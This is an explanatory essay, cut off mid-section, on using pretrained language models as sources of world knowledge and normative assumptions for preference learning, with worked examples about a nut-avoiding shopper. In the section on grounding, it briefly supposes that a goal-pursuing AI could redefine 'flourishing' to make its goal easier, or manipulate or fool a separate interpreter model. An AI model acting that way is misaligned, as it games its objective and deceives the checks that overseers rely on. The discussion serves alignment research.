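# Pretrained language models as sources of world knowledge for preference learning

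## What preference learning has to know about the world

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, comparisons, demonstrations or answers. Shopping sites do it with clicks and purchases, robots with corrections from the people who work beside them, and chatbot developers with raters' judgments of paired replies. The result is usually a reward function, which gives each state or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A machine can then look for whatever scores highest.

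A preference learning system has to infer a person's reward function, which represents what they want, from their behaviour. To do this, it needs to know what options the person had, what each would have led to, and what the person knew at the time. Most methods take these facts as given, but a pretrained language model, which is trained to predict text, might supply them instead. The mathematics shows most clearly how much the inference depends on getting these facts right.

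### From choices to rewards

Comparisons are the simplest data. A person sees two options, perhaps two clips of a robot moving, and picks one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the prevalent way to model that pick, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the options $x_1$ and $x_2$ have rewards $r(x_1)$ and $r(x_2)$, the person prefers the first with probability

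$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x_2)-r(x_1)\big)}.$$

Two options with equal rewards have an even chance of being picked. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The learner searches for the reward function that makes the recorded picks most probable.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, typically a sequence of actions such as driving a car or crossing a room. To do this, it must assume something about how a person's preferences lead to her actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three usual assumptions. The first is that the person acts optimally. The second is that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so she is more likely to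 choose better options but doesn't always do so. The third is that she maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions random.

Boltzmann rationality covers more ground than it seems to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can describe comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. The person chooses an option $c$ from a set $C$, and a map $\psi$ turns each option into the course of events $\xi$ that it brings about:

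$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfect choice. With two options and $\beta=1$, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. If $C$ contains every path she could have taken, the formula becomes a form of inverse reinforcement learning. For the off switch, $C$ contains pressing the button and leaving it alone, and $\psi$ maps the press to the robot's actions so far followed by standing still. The press then counts as a comparison between stopping there and carrying on.

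Bayes' rule turns the formula round. Starting from a prior $P(r)$ over reward functions, the learner computes

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\,P(r).$$

### Four kinds of fact

The formula of Jeon and colleagues treats the person as if she knew what her options lead to. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, dropped that assumption and made her beliefs a hidden variable, which their algorithm infers together with her preferences. Combining the two ideas, and writing $\phi$ for the features of an outcome that the reward depends on, gives

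$$P(r\mid c)\;\propto\; P(r)\sum_{b,\,C}P(b,C\mid r)\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c,b)}[r(\phi(\xi))]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c',b)}[r(\phi(\xi))]\big)}.$$

Here $b$ is what she believes about the situation, and $\psi(c,b)$ is what option $c$ would lead to if $b$ were true. Every symbol on the right except $\beta$, $r$ and $c$ stands for something the learner has to know or guess about the world. These guesses fall into four kinds.

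| Fact | Place in the formula | For a shopper choosing a snack bar |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter | $\phi$ | Nuts matter, the colour of the wrapper probably does not |
| What actions lead to | $\psi$ | Buying the bar leads to eating nuts |
| What the person believed and could do | $b$ and $C$ | Whether she read the label, and whether the shop had a bar without nuts |
| What people commonly want | $P(r)$ | The share of shoppers who avoid nuts |

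**Which features matter.** A handful of choices is too few to determine a separate weight for every detail of the world, so the learner describes outcomes by a short list of features and learns a weight for each. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug, and its reward has separate weights for staying off the rug, not dirtying it, and reaching the goal. If a designer leaves out dirt, the learner will attribute a person's detour around the rug to one of the remaining features. A long list makes the weights harder to determine. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) take their features from the internal representations of a pretrained network and learn a weight for each. Every comparison rules out part of the space of possible weights, but they note that the remaining part is often large.

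To learn someone's preferences from her actions, a system has to know what those actions lead to. Suppose she spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans point out that a system that assumes she loves boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A system can infer that she is working toward the goal only if it knows that the task leads to it. This better explanation predicts just one more day correctly, and small errors elsewhere in the model could cancel that gain.

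**What the person believed and could do.** If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours has to conclude that she wanted something else, such as the walk. Evans and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a noodle shop is closed and the person may or may not know it. If she firmly believes it is open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route. If she does not, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles. Raters have limited views too. Kaufmann and colleagues recount a robot control task in which the agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the raters' single camera angle. An algorithm can make the same kind of error about a person's options. If it assumes that she could have done something that was impossible for her, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it.

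Preference learning also has to account for a person's mistakes, because they affect how well her actions reflect what she wants. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference that used the correct model of a person's bias with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond her planning horizon. If she is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, she appears to value the nearby reward about as much as the distant one.

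When a system has observed little of a person's behaviour, the preferences it infers depend heavily on its prior. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors over bounded ranges, a reasonable placeholder when no facts about what people commonly want are available. For most everyday matters such facts exist, and a system that ignores them has to ask each new user about preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting to avoid poisonous food.

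### A shopper and a bar with nuts

Suppose ten percent of shoppers avoid nuts, and a shopper buys a snack bar that contains nuts. An avoider who has read the label buys such a bar with probability 0.05. Anyone else, including an avoider who has not read the label, buys it with probability 0.5. Under a Boltzmann choice model with $\beta=1$ and not buying worth zero, the bar is worth about −2.9 to an avoider who knows what is in it and zero to everyone else.

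The missing fact is $q$, the chance that an avoider reads the label. An avoider buys the bar with probability $0.05q + 0.5(1-q)$, so after one purchase

$$P(\text{avoider}\mid\text{buys}) = \frac{0.1\,[0.05q+0.5(1-q)]}{0.1\,[0.05q+0.5(1-q)]+0.9\times 0.5}.$$

| Chance that the label is read | Chance that an avoider buys | P(avoider) after one purchase | P(avoider) after three purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
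| 80% | 0.14 | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.41 | 8.4% | 5.8% |

The last column assumes that she reads or skips the label independently each time. The two estimates differ by a factor of less than three after one purchase and more than twenty after three, though both learners have observed the same behavior. One learner would then fill her basket with almond bars without checking with her, while the other would still have reason to ask.

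Including the occasions when she leaves the bar on the shelf does not fix this. If she avoids nuts but reads labels only 20% of the time, she buys the bar on about 41 of 100 occasions. After those 100 occasions, a learner that assumes the correct label-reading rate raises its probability that she avoids nuts from 10% to only about 36%. A learner that assumes she reads labels 80% of the time predicts 14 purchases from someone who avoids nuts and 50 from anyone else. Because 41 is much closer to 50, this learner ends up assigning a probability of less than one in a billion to her avoiding nuts.

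Treating label-reading as independent across purchases is also a factual assumption. If each shopper instead either always reads labels or never does, the probability that the shopper avoids nuts after three purchases, at the 80% rate, is 2.2% rather than 0.2%. The rate $q$ should also be the rate among avoiders, not the average over all shoppers, because people who do not avoid nuts buy at the same rate whether they read the label or not. Among avoiders, people with a dangerous allergy probably read labels far more often than people with a mild dislike.

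The system cannot also estimate $q$ from her purchases alone, because a strict avoider who rarely looks at the label buys the bar as often as a shopper who reads every label and mildly dislikes nuts. The second shopper values the bar at −0.36 and also buys it 41 times in 100. Watching whether she turns the packet over would help here, but the difficulty is general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how she turns wants into actions.

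### How much damage a wrong fact does

The procrastination example in Steinhardt and Evans shows the same pattern over time. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. A model that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise assigns a very high probability, by the sixth day of delay, to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model attributes the whole episode to noise, and the probability returns roughly to its starting value. A second model, which allows that she may overweight the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

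Skalse and Abate studied such errors in general. Their 2022 analysis describes what learning converges to in the limit of infinite data, so more observation cannot remove the errors it finds. Errors in $\beta$ are harmless in that limit. The reward enters the Boltzmann formula only as the product $\beta r$, so a wrong $\beta$ rescales the inferred reward without changing how it ranks behaviours. With little data and a fixed prior, $\beta$ still governs how far each choice moves the estimate. But for the standard models, the inferred reward is guaranteed to recommend the same behaviour as the true one only if the learner is exactly right about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly right facts would give nearly right rewards, but left the question open.

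In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all ways of behaving identically. They prove that if the learner has any error, however small, in its model of what actions lead to, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, which is about the distance between two nearly unrelated reward functions.

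A small error about the world can lead a preference learner to a large error about what to do. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B, and the learner believes the odds are even. The learner can infer only the action's average value from behaviour. If that average is zero, rewards of +1000 for A and −1000 for B fit the behaviour as well as rewards of zero for both. But if the true chance of A is 51%, the action is worth +20 under the larger rewards, rather than the zero the learner inferred.

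The calculation also shows that the theorem depends on the learner counting rewards of ±1000 as candidates. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates may remove the bad cases, provided that the true reward remains among them. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, which describes how a person's wants lead to her actions. Skalse and Abate object that one of those assumptions is opaque and that the measure of distance between rewards is poor, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every pair of behaviours in opposite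 order.

The objection to the distance measure seems right, but the worst case is a poor guide to the typical one. Shoppers don't value a snack bar a thousand times more than everything else in the shop. Knowing roughly what people want can partly limit the harm from mistakes about consequences. However, even without extreme rewards, a wrong reading rate in the nut example led to a confident false conclusion.

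### Text as a source of facts

A pretrained language model is a neural network whose developers have fitted it to a very large body of text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to lower

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the total surprise at the tokens that actually follow. A network that has had no further training is a base model. A post-trained model has had further tuning on instructions or feedback, as the models behind chatbots have.

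A network trained on this objective learns facts because they help it predict text, even though the objective doesn't mention them. Suppose a woman with a nut allergy in a story turns over a packet and sees the word "almonds". In the next sentence, she is more likely to put the packet back than to open it. To assign probabilities well across many such passages, including combinations that no earlier text contains, a network needs something that works like the knowledge that almonds are nuts, that allergic people avoid them, and that people read labels to find out what food contains. People often write about what they want, what they did about it and what they had failed to notice, so text contains evidence of all four kinds of fact.

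The argument makes it plausible, but does not show, that text prediction teaches such facts. A model can predict well without the mechanism one would expect. Steinhardt and Evans recall that models which predicted each word from the few before it outscored models built on grammatical trees, although linguists had good reason to think that language has tree structure. Text is also a skewed sample of what people do. There is little reason to write about a shopper who skips the label and comes to no harm, so the frequency of label-reading in text may differ greatly from its frequency in shops.

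Can a language model supply the missing number, in this case the chance that a person who avoids nuts has read the label? Researchers can get a number out of such a model in several ways, from reading its token probabilities to asking it for a percentage. The answer for label-reading is right or wrong, and someone could check it in a supermarket. But a preference learner needs thousands of such numbers, and nobody has measured most of them.

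## Can a language model supply the assumptions that behaviour cannot?

A learner could predict everything a person will ever do and still not know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem for this extreme case. They give the learner the person's complete policy $\pi$, which specifies her action in every situation. They model the policy as $p(R)=\pi$, where $R$ is her reward function and the planner $p$ is a function that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of her skill, biases and errors. The learner has to recover $R$ from $\pi$ alone.

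For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Any hypothesis about what a person wants can therefore fit her behaviour, as long as it is paired with a suitable hypothesis about the mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous even when the learner knows the planner. Some of that ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards, is harmless, and some disappears once the learner has seen the person act in enough different environments. More observation doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already has the whole policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*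 (2025) explains that behaviour doesn't fully determine an agent's model of the world either.

### Three bad explanations of a snack

Suppose a shop sells an oat bar and an almond bar, and a shopper with a nut allergy always takes the oat bar. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy at all. For this shopper they look like this:

| Pair | Reward for oat bar | Reward for almond bar | What the planner does | What a machine maximising the reward gives her |
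|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Takes the oat bar whatever the rewards are | Either bar |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the bar with the higher immediate reward | The oat bar |
| Anti-greedy planner, negated reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the bar with the lower immediate reward | The almond bar |

All three pairs predict her purchases perfectly, and one of them would put her in hospital.

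The greedy pair looks right only because she made no mistake. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. If a misleading wrapper on another shelf leads her to take a bar with nuts, that purchase also gets a reward of 1. A machine that maximised this reward would repeat all her errors, so it could never help her do better than she does alone.

Acting cautiously does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result on corrupted reward signals to show that a machine that knows nothing about the reward function risks at least half of the maximum possible regret, whatever it does. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the machine gets. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the maximum regret for one snack is 2, which occurs when the machine picks a bar worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected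 regret to 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst case.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many explanations fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

A program can get the policy from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because a program can build each of them from the policy with a few extra instructions. For the indifferent pair, with $p_\pi$ as the planner that always outputs $\pi$, this gives

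$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The same bound holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The opposite of the correct explanation also fits the behaviour. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$, and the two pairs differ in length by only a few instructions. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one in favour of the shorter pair. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. In a language built around costs instead of rewards, the correct pair, $p$ and $R$, needs the extra minus sign.

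Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The policy includes the prices, but not the fact that the digits' influence was an error or how large the error was. People also disagree about how to interpret behaviour. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument.

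This part of the case is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. A reasonable explanation of a person is surely complex, but so is her policy, and only the difference in complexity matters. If the shortest program for her behaviour worked by representing her wants and planning to satisfy them, simplicity would favour the reasonable pair, though it would still have trouble excluding the mirror image.

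The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### Kasparov and his daughter

Around the start of 2023, Armstrong concluded in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that if people share these assumptions, they have probably written them down many times. He began with an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, had been trying to lose and had won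 by mistake.

Armstrong agreed about that game. But he had played chess against his young daughter and tried to lose without letting her notice. Sometimes he won anyway, because she missed the trick he had left open for her. A learner that saw only the moves of such a game would record a win by the stronger player, as in Kasparov's case. The two games differ in context, such as who the opponent is and whether the money at stake is real or Monopoly money. Armstrong reads the theorem as a warning that a machine will not automatically understand what context means.

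Armstrong argued that language models have learned descriptions of human normative assumptions from text, and that a prompt can draw them out. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and had made a second-best queen move, then asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did, and it mentioned the money and the prestige. When Armstrong replaced Deep Blue with a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning. In another prompt, a narrator grew red in the face and shouted insults at some people. GPT-3's answer was that the narrator didn't seem to want to help them, and further prompting produced a context in which he might.

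A few prompts to one old model illustrate the idea but do not test it. The prompt about the daughter also gives away much of the answer, since it states that Kasparov was trying to encourage her. A commenter under the post found that the answers depended on how OpenAI had trained the model. A version tuned on human feedback reproduced Armstrong's results, while the original base model produced a wide range of creative but useless continuations. The base model may have contained the same knowledge, but the model gave that knowledge as an answer only after further training, guided by people OpenAI had chosen.

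### Tests on newer models

*MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) has since tested goal inference more systematically. It has 600 multiple-choice questions about the motives and behaviour of people described in 200 scenarios. Some questions give the behaviour and ask for the motive, as Armstrong did. Others give the motive and ask what the person would do, or ask for both. GPT-4o did best of the 29 models, choosing the agreed human answer 81% of the time. Prompting the models to reason step by step made most of them worse. Yong and colleagues suggest that this reasoning leads models to pick the most logical motive, whereas people would pick the one that suits the situation. A preference learner with this fault would treat people as more rational than they are.

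The models in *MotiveBench* date from 2024 or earlier. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task from the psychology of understanding other minds. The strongest model scored above 80% overall, and questions about desires and emotions were among the easiest. But average accuracy was about 95% on questions about people with several desires and only about 60% on a task about subjective tastes, which children master early. Recognising that people's tastes differ is basic to learning one person's preferences.

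Both benchmarks score a model against human consensus. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) used problems in which the goal is known, because each sequence of actions comes from a plan for a particular goal. The tasks included stacking blocks and delivering packages. A model received a list of candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the actions, and had to pick the most likely goal. The comparison method counts how many of each goal's required steps have already occurred.

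| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting required steps | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the method ranked joint highest. This rule overstates the language models' accuracy when evidence is scarce, because given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 named between four and five goals on average, while the step-counting method named 1.3.

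GPT-4o did no better with the full sequence than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues describe it as anchored to its prior knowledge and unable to use more evidence. For preference learning, this suggests using the language model for background knowledge and another procedure to weigh the observed behaviour. The test has only a narrow bearing on the theorem because its plans contain no deliberate losses or biases, so it doesn't require separating wants from errors.

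### Asking for goals or predicting behaviour

A commenter under Armstrong's post, apparently Mindermann since he refers to the theorem as "our paper", proposed such a division. He would give a language model a goal and ask what a person with that goal would do. An algorithm could then search for goals that predict the observed behaviour. A reply pointed out that a language model already maps behaviour to goals directly. The commenter thought that mapping was unreliable because writers seldom state the goal behind an action, and when they do they are often wrong or leave things out, whereas behaviour is easier to describe.

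The proposal fits the mathematics well. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy given a reward function as

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and point out that it has no value until someone specifies $P(p)$, a probability for each planner. A language model that predicts what someone who wants noodles will do supplies an estimate of the left-hand side directly. The anti-greedy planner then drops out, because people who write that a woman wants noodles go on to describe her walking toward the noodle shop. Text contains the ordinary meaning of "wants", and that meaning rules out someone who reliably does the opposite.

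Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tried this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. A person looking for lunch in a set of connected rooms can see an open Chinese restaurant from the first room. She walks past it until she can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that she likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. GPT-4o estimated how likely each step was under each of 20 possible preferences, given what she had seen so far, and Bayes' rule combined the estimates. This method gave the best explanation a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o was asked directly and 11.9% when it was told to reason step by step. All 20 possibilities started at 5%, so asking directly made the best explanation seem less likely than it had at the start. When the Japanese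 restaurant was open and she still turned back, the combined method gave that explanation only 0.3% and shifted much of the probability to weak or changeable preferences.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model in a small artificial world with a short list of possible preferences. In richer settings, predicting behaviour may be harder than identifying mental states. *DialToM* (2026) cites two benchmarks on which leading models identify people's mental states but fail to use them to predict behaviour, and a survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), also lists predicting what others will do as one of the models' weaknesses. The restaurant task requires less, since the model only has to judge which of a few possible steps suits each preference.

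The commenter himself named other difficulties. A language model needs the goal in words, but the machine that will act on it needs a function that returns numbers. A person's true reward function may be too complicated for anyone to have described it, so the model would have to predict behaviour from goals unlike any in its training text. Even with a language model, several goals may predict the same behaviour.

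### What people would judge and what a machine should do

Suppose a language model could perfectly predict what any group of people would say about anyone's motives. Its predictions would be empirical claims that a researcher could check with a survey, but a survey could not establish whether a machine should act on what the group says.

Take a smoker who buys a packet a day and says that he wants to stop. A language model might predict that he would call the purchases a weakness, that his drinking friends would say he enjoys smoking and should be left alone, that his doctor would side with his wish to stop, and that he will give a different answer after dinner. Even if all these predictions are correct, someone still has to decide whose verdict counts as what he wants, and under what conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change people's judgments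 of their own values, so asking the smoker doesn't remove the need to decide.

Armstrong wrote that models have absorbed *descriptions* of normative assumptions, and that the theorem remains true. A designer who builds a system that treats the model's answer as the person's real goal is still adding a normative assumption, but one that is much easier to state than a complete account of human bias. The designer can write "what she would say on reflection, when sober and informed" in one line and leave the details to the model, and other people can read that line and object to it.

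The benchmarks provide little evidence about the cases where this choice matters most. Yong and colleagues reworked questions on which their annotators disagreed, and Tong and colleagues revised or discarded such items. This makes the scoring fair, but it leaves out many of the cases in which a preference learner would have to choose between conflicting views.

Another commenter under Armstrong's post hoped to avoid normative assumptions by using evidence other than behaviour. The commenter argued that natural selection made people, so their rewards should correlate with reproductive success, and their imperfect decision-making should be efficient for the environment it evolved in. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that many biases might be efficient uses of limited thought in an ancestral environment. They judged it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that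 it equates human goals with evolution's goals, even though people who understand evolution still use contraception.

Natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that likes food and plans well eats the same meals, and leaves as many descendants, as one that hates food and always acts against its own preferences. We therefore cannot use evolution to distinguish a planner and reward function from the same pair with both reversed, unless we first assume that an animal wants whatever its behaviour is good at getting. That assumption is sensible but normative. Evolutionary facts are more useful once we have made it, for example as evidence about which tastes are common.

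### Whether the words refer to anything

Armstrong added a caveat to his own proposal. Because a language model handles descriptions of behaviour and goals, a machine might talk fluently about "ensuring human flourishing" without meaning what people mean by "human" or "flourishing". This is the problem of grounding, or linking a word to what it refers to. He also noted that nobody has definitions of these words that cover every future situation, so a machine would have to extend them to new situations as people would.

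The first commenter to reply thought the worry very silly because patterns in text reflect the world. "Dogs are mammals" is a more common phrase than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. The defence of the caveat was that a machine with an accurate model of the world may still misuse words. If its goal is to ensure human flourishing, the goal becomes easier to reach when the meaning of "flourishing" shifts to something less demanding. The commenter answered that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled the system interpreting it. The reply was that separating the two creates another danger, since the system pursuing the goal could then manipulate or fool the interpreter.

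The commenter seems right about ordinary words, and the remaining disagreement is about what happens when a machine optimises against a model's judgement. But preference learning has a grounding problem before any optimisation starts. The theorem is about behaviour, but a language model receives a description of behaviour that someone has already interpreted. In the Kasparov example, the raw behaviour was a queen moving to d3. Armstrong's prompt added that the move was second-best, who the opponent was, and what was at stake. A robot would have to notice these facts and decide that they were worth mentioning before a language model could infer motives from them.

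### Was understanding values ever the hard part?

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) started a long dispute over how much of the problem of making AI systems act well is solved if we can learn what people value from language models. Barnett addressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who have argued for years that the problem is very hard.

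Barnett distinguished three achievements. An AI system might understand human values internally, which is of limited use if it lies or stays silent. Its developers might have an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome and people can inspect and query. Or the system might care about human values and act on them. Barnett's claim was about the explicit function. He did not claim that MIRI had thought understanding would be hard, or that GPT-4 cares about anything. MIRI's researchers had described obtaining such a function as a serious obstacle, and Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Yet by 2023 anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer close to an average person's. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had said and that its researchers should be somewhat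 more optimistic.

Barnett drew support from Yudkowsky's example of a badly specified wish. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, but forgets to add that she should arrive alive and unhurt. Barnett read the essay as saying that the judgments missing from the wish are in the wisher's head and hard to extract. A language model can now supply those judgments.

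Yudkowsky replied that he had never "since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and the difficult part is getting anything into them at all. He compared good predictions to low-friction ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might belong in the finished device but give no reason for optimism about building it. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

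A third participant offered a summary that Barnett accepted. Human values were supposed to be hard to specify because they are complex, but a very short program can now point to them by asking GPT what is good. A critic replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short and solves nothing. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the system could share the system's information and follow its reasoning at full speed.

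Another critic made what may be the best argument against Barnett, which is that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. Which goal a trained system ends up with depends on how easy the desired goal is to specify relative to the alternatives, and that relative ease may not have improved.

The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity. They acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language, and a pretrained language model works like a new programming language in which "what this shopper wants" and "the opposite of what this shopper wants" are both short expressions. A designer who writes the reward function by hand can choose the right one, so Barnett is right that, for such a designer, a task that once looked close to impossible now takes a sentence and a good model. A designer who relies on training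 that rewards good behaviour can't make that choice because, as the theorem shows, more than one goal can produce the same behaviour.

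## Turning a language model's knowledge into numbers

In the nut-bar example, a designer has to get a value from the language model for $q$, the chance that someone who avoids nuts has read the label. The model produces text and a probability for each possible next token, so the designer needs a procedure that turns one of these into an elicited prior, a probability distribution that the learner adopts before it sees any data from the task. Researchers have tried five procedures.

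| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answer tokens | A question with fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no" | The model's probability for each answer | The probability reflects how well the words fit, not how often the thing happens |
| Ask for a distribution | A description of the quantity | Parameters, such as a mean and a standard deviation | The distribution is too narrow or too wide |
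| Sample answers or invent data | A request for one case, repeated many times | Cases to count or to add to real data | The cases vary too little, or copy records from the training text |
| Iterated in-context learning | Made-up observations based on the model's last answer | Samples from the prior implicit in its answers | The method breaks down if the model always gives its single best answer |
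| Write a probabilistic program | A description of the whole problem | Priors and a formula for how the data arise | The program runs but leaves out something important |

### Comparing the probabilities of answer tokens

Suppose a prompt describes a shopper who avoids nuts. It then asks whether she read the label and ends just before the answer. The designer takes the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescales them to sum to one.

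Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, used this procedure with GPT-3 in three experiments. The first selected features for prediction. The prompt described the task, gave worked examples with explanations, and ended with the name of a new variable. If $c$ is the prompt and the possible answers are Y for important and N for unimportant, the variable's score is

$$\text{score}(c)=\log p(\text{Y}\mid c)-\log p(\text{N}\mid c).$$

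Choi and colleagues used GPT-3 to score variables and kept those above a threshold. For predicting whether a Californian's commute takes more than 20 minutes, this left 59 of 281 census variables. A random forest classifier was right 83% of the time with those variables and 74% with all of them. With logistic regression, the gain was only one percentage point, and a standard statistical method for discarding variables did just as well.

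The second experiment asked which of two variables causes the other. Here the language model's answer enters Bayes' rule as a prior. If $D$ is the data,

$$\log\frac{P(x\to y\mid D)}{P(y\to x\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(x\to y\mid c)}{p(y\to x\mid c)}+\log\frac{P(D\mid x\to y)}{P(D\mid y\to x)}.$$

The first term on the right comes from GPT-3, using only the names and descriptions of the variables, and the second comes from an algorithm that uses only the measurements. The algorithm alone found the correct direction for 58.7% of pairs, GPT-3 alone for 83.5%, and the two together for 84.5%. The pairs come from a public benchmark, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-3's training data. The prompt also included a worked example about altitude and radiation, which is similar to a test pair about altitude and rainfall.

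Token probabilities depend on how an answer is worded. Choi and colleagues compared only the first token of each answer, so they had to move shared words into the prompt when the names of both variables began the same way, as with the temperature on one day and the next. Similarly, a model answering a yes-or-no question may divide its probability of agreeing among "yes", "Yes" and "she did", and a designer who reads only one of these will underestimate the total.

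### A robot that is not waterproof

The third experiment is the closest to preference learning because it produced a reward. A simulated robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, but the environment does not penalize it for doing so. Choi and colleagues used GPT-3 to supply the missing penalty.

Their prompt introduced a series of judgments about a navigation robot and stated: "The robot is not waterproof." It then gave three sample judgments. Entering a blank square was neutral, entering a square with a pit was bad, and entering a square with money was good. Finally, it asked for a judgment on entering a square at some distance from water. The new reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

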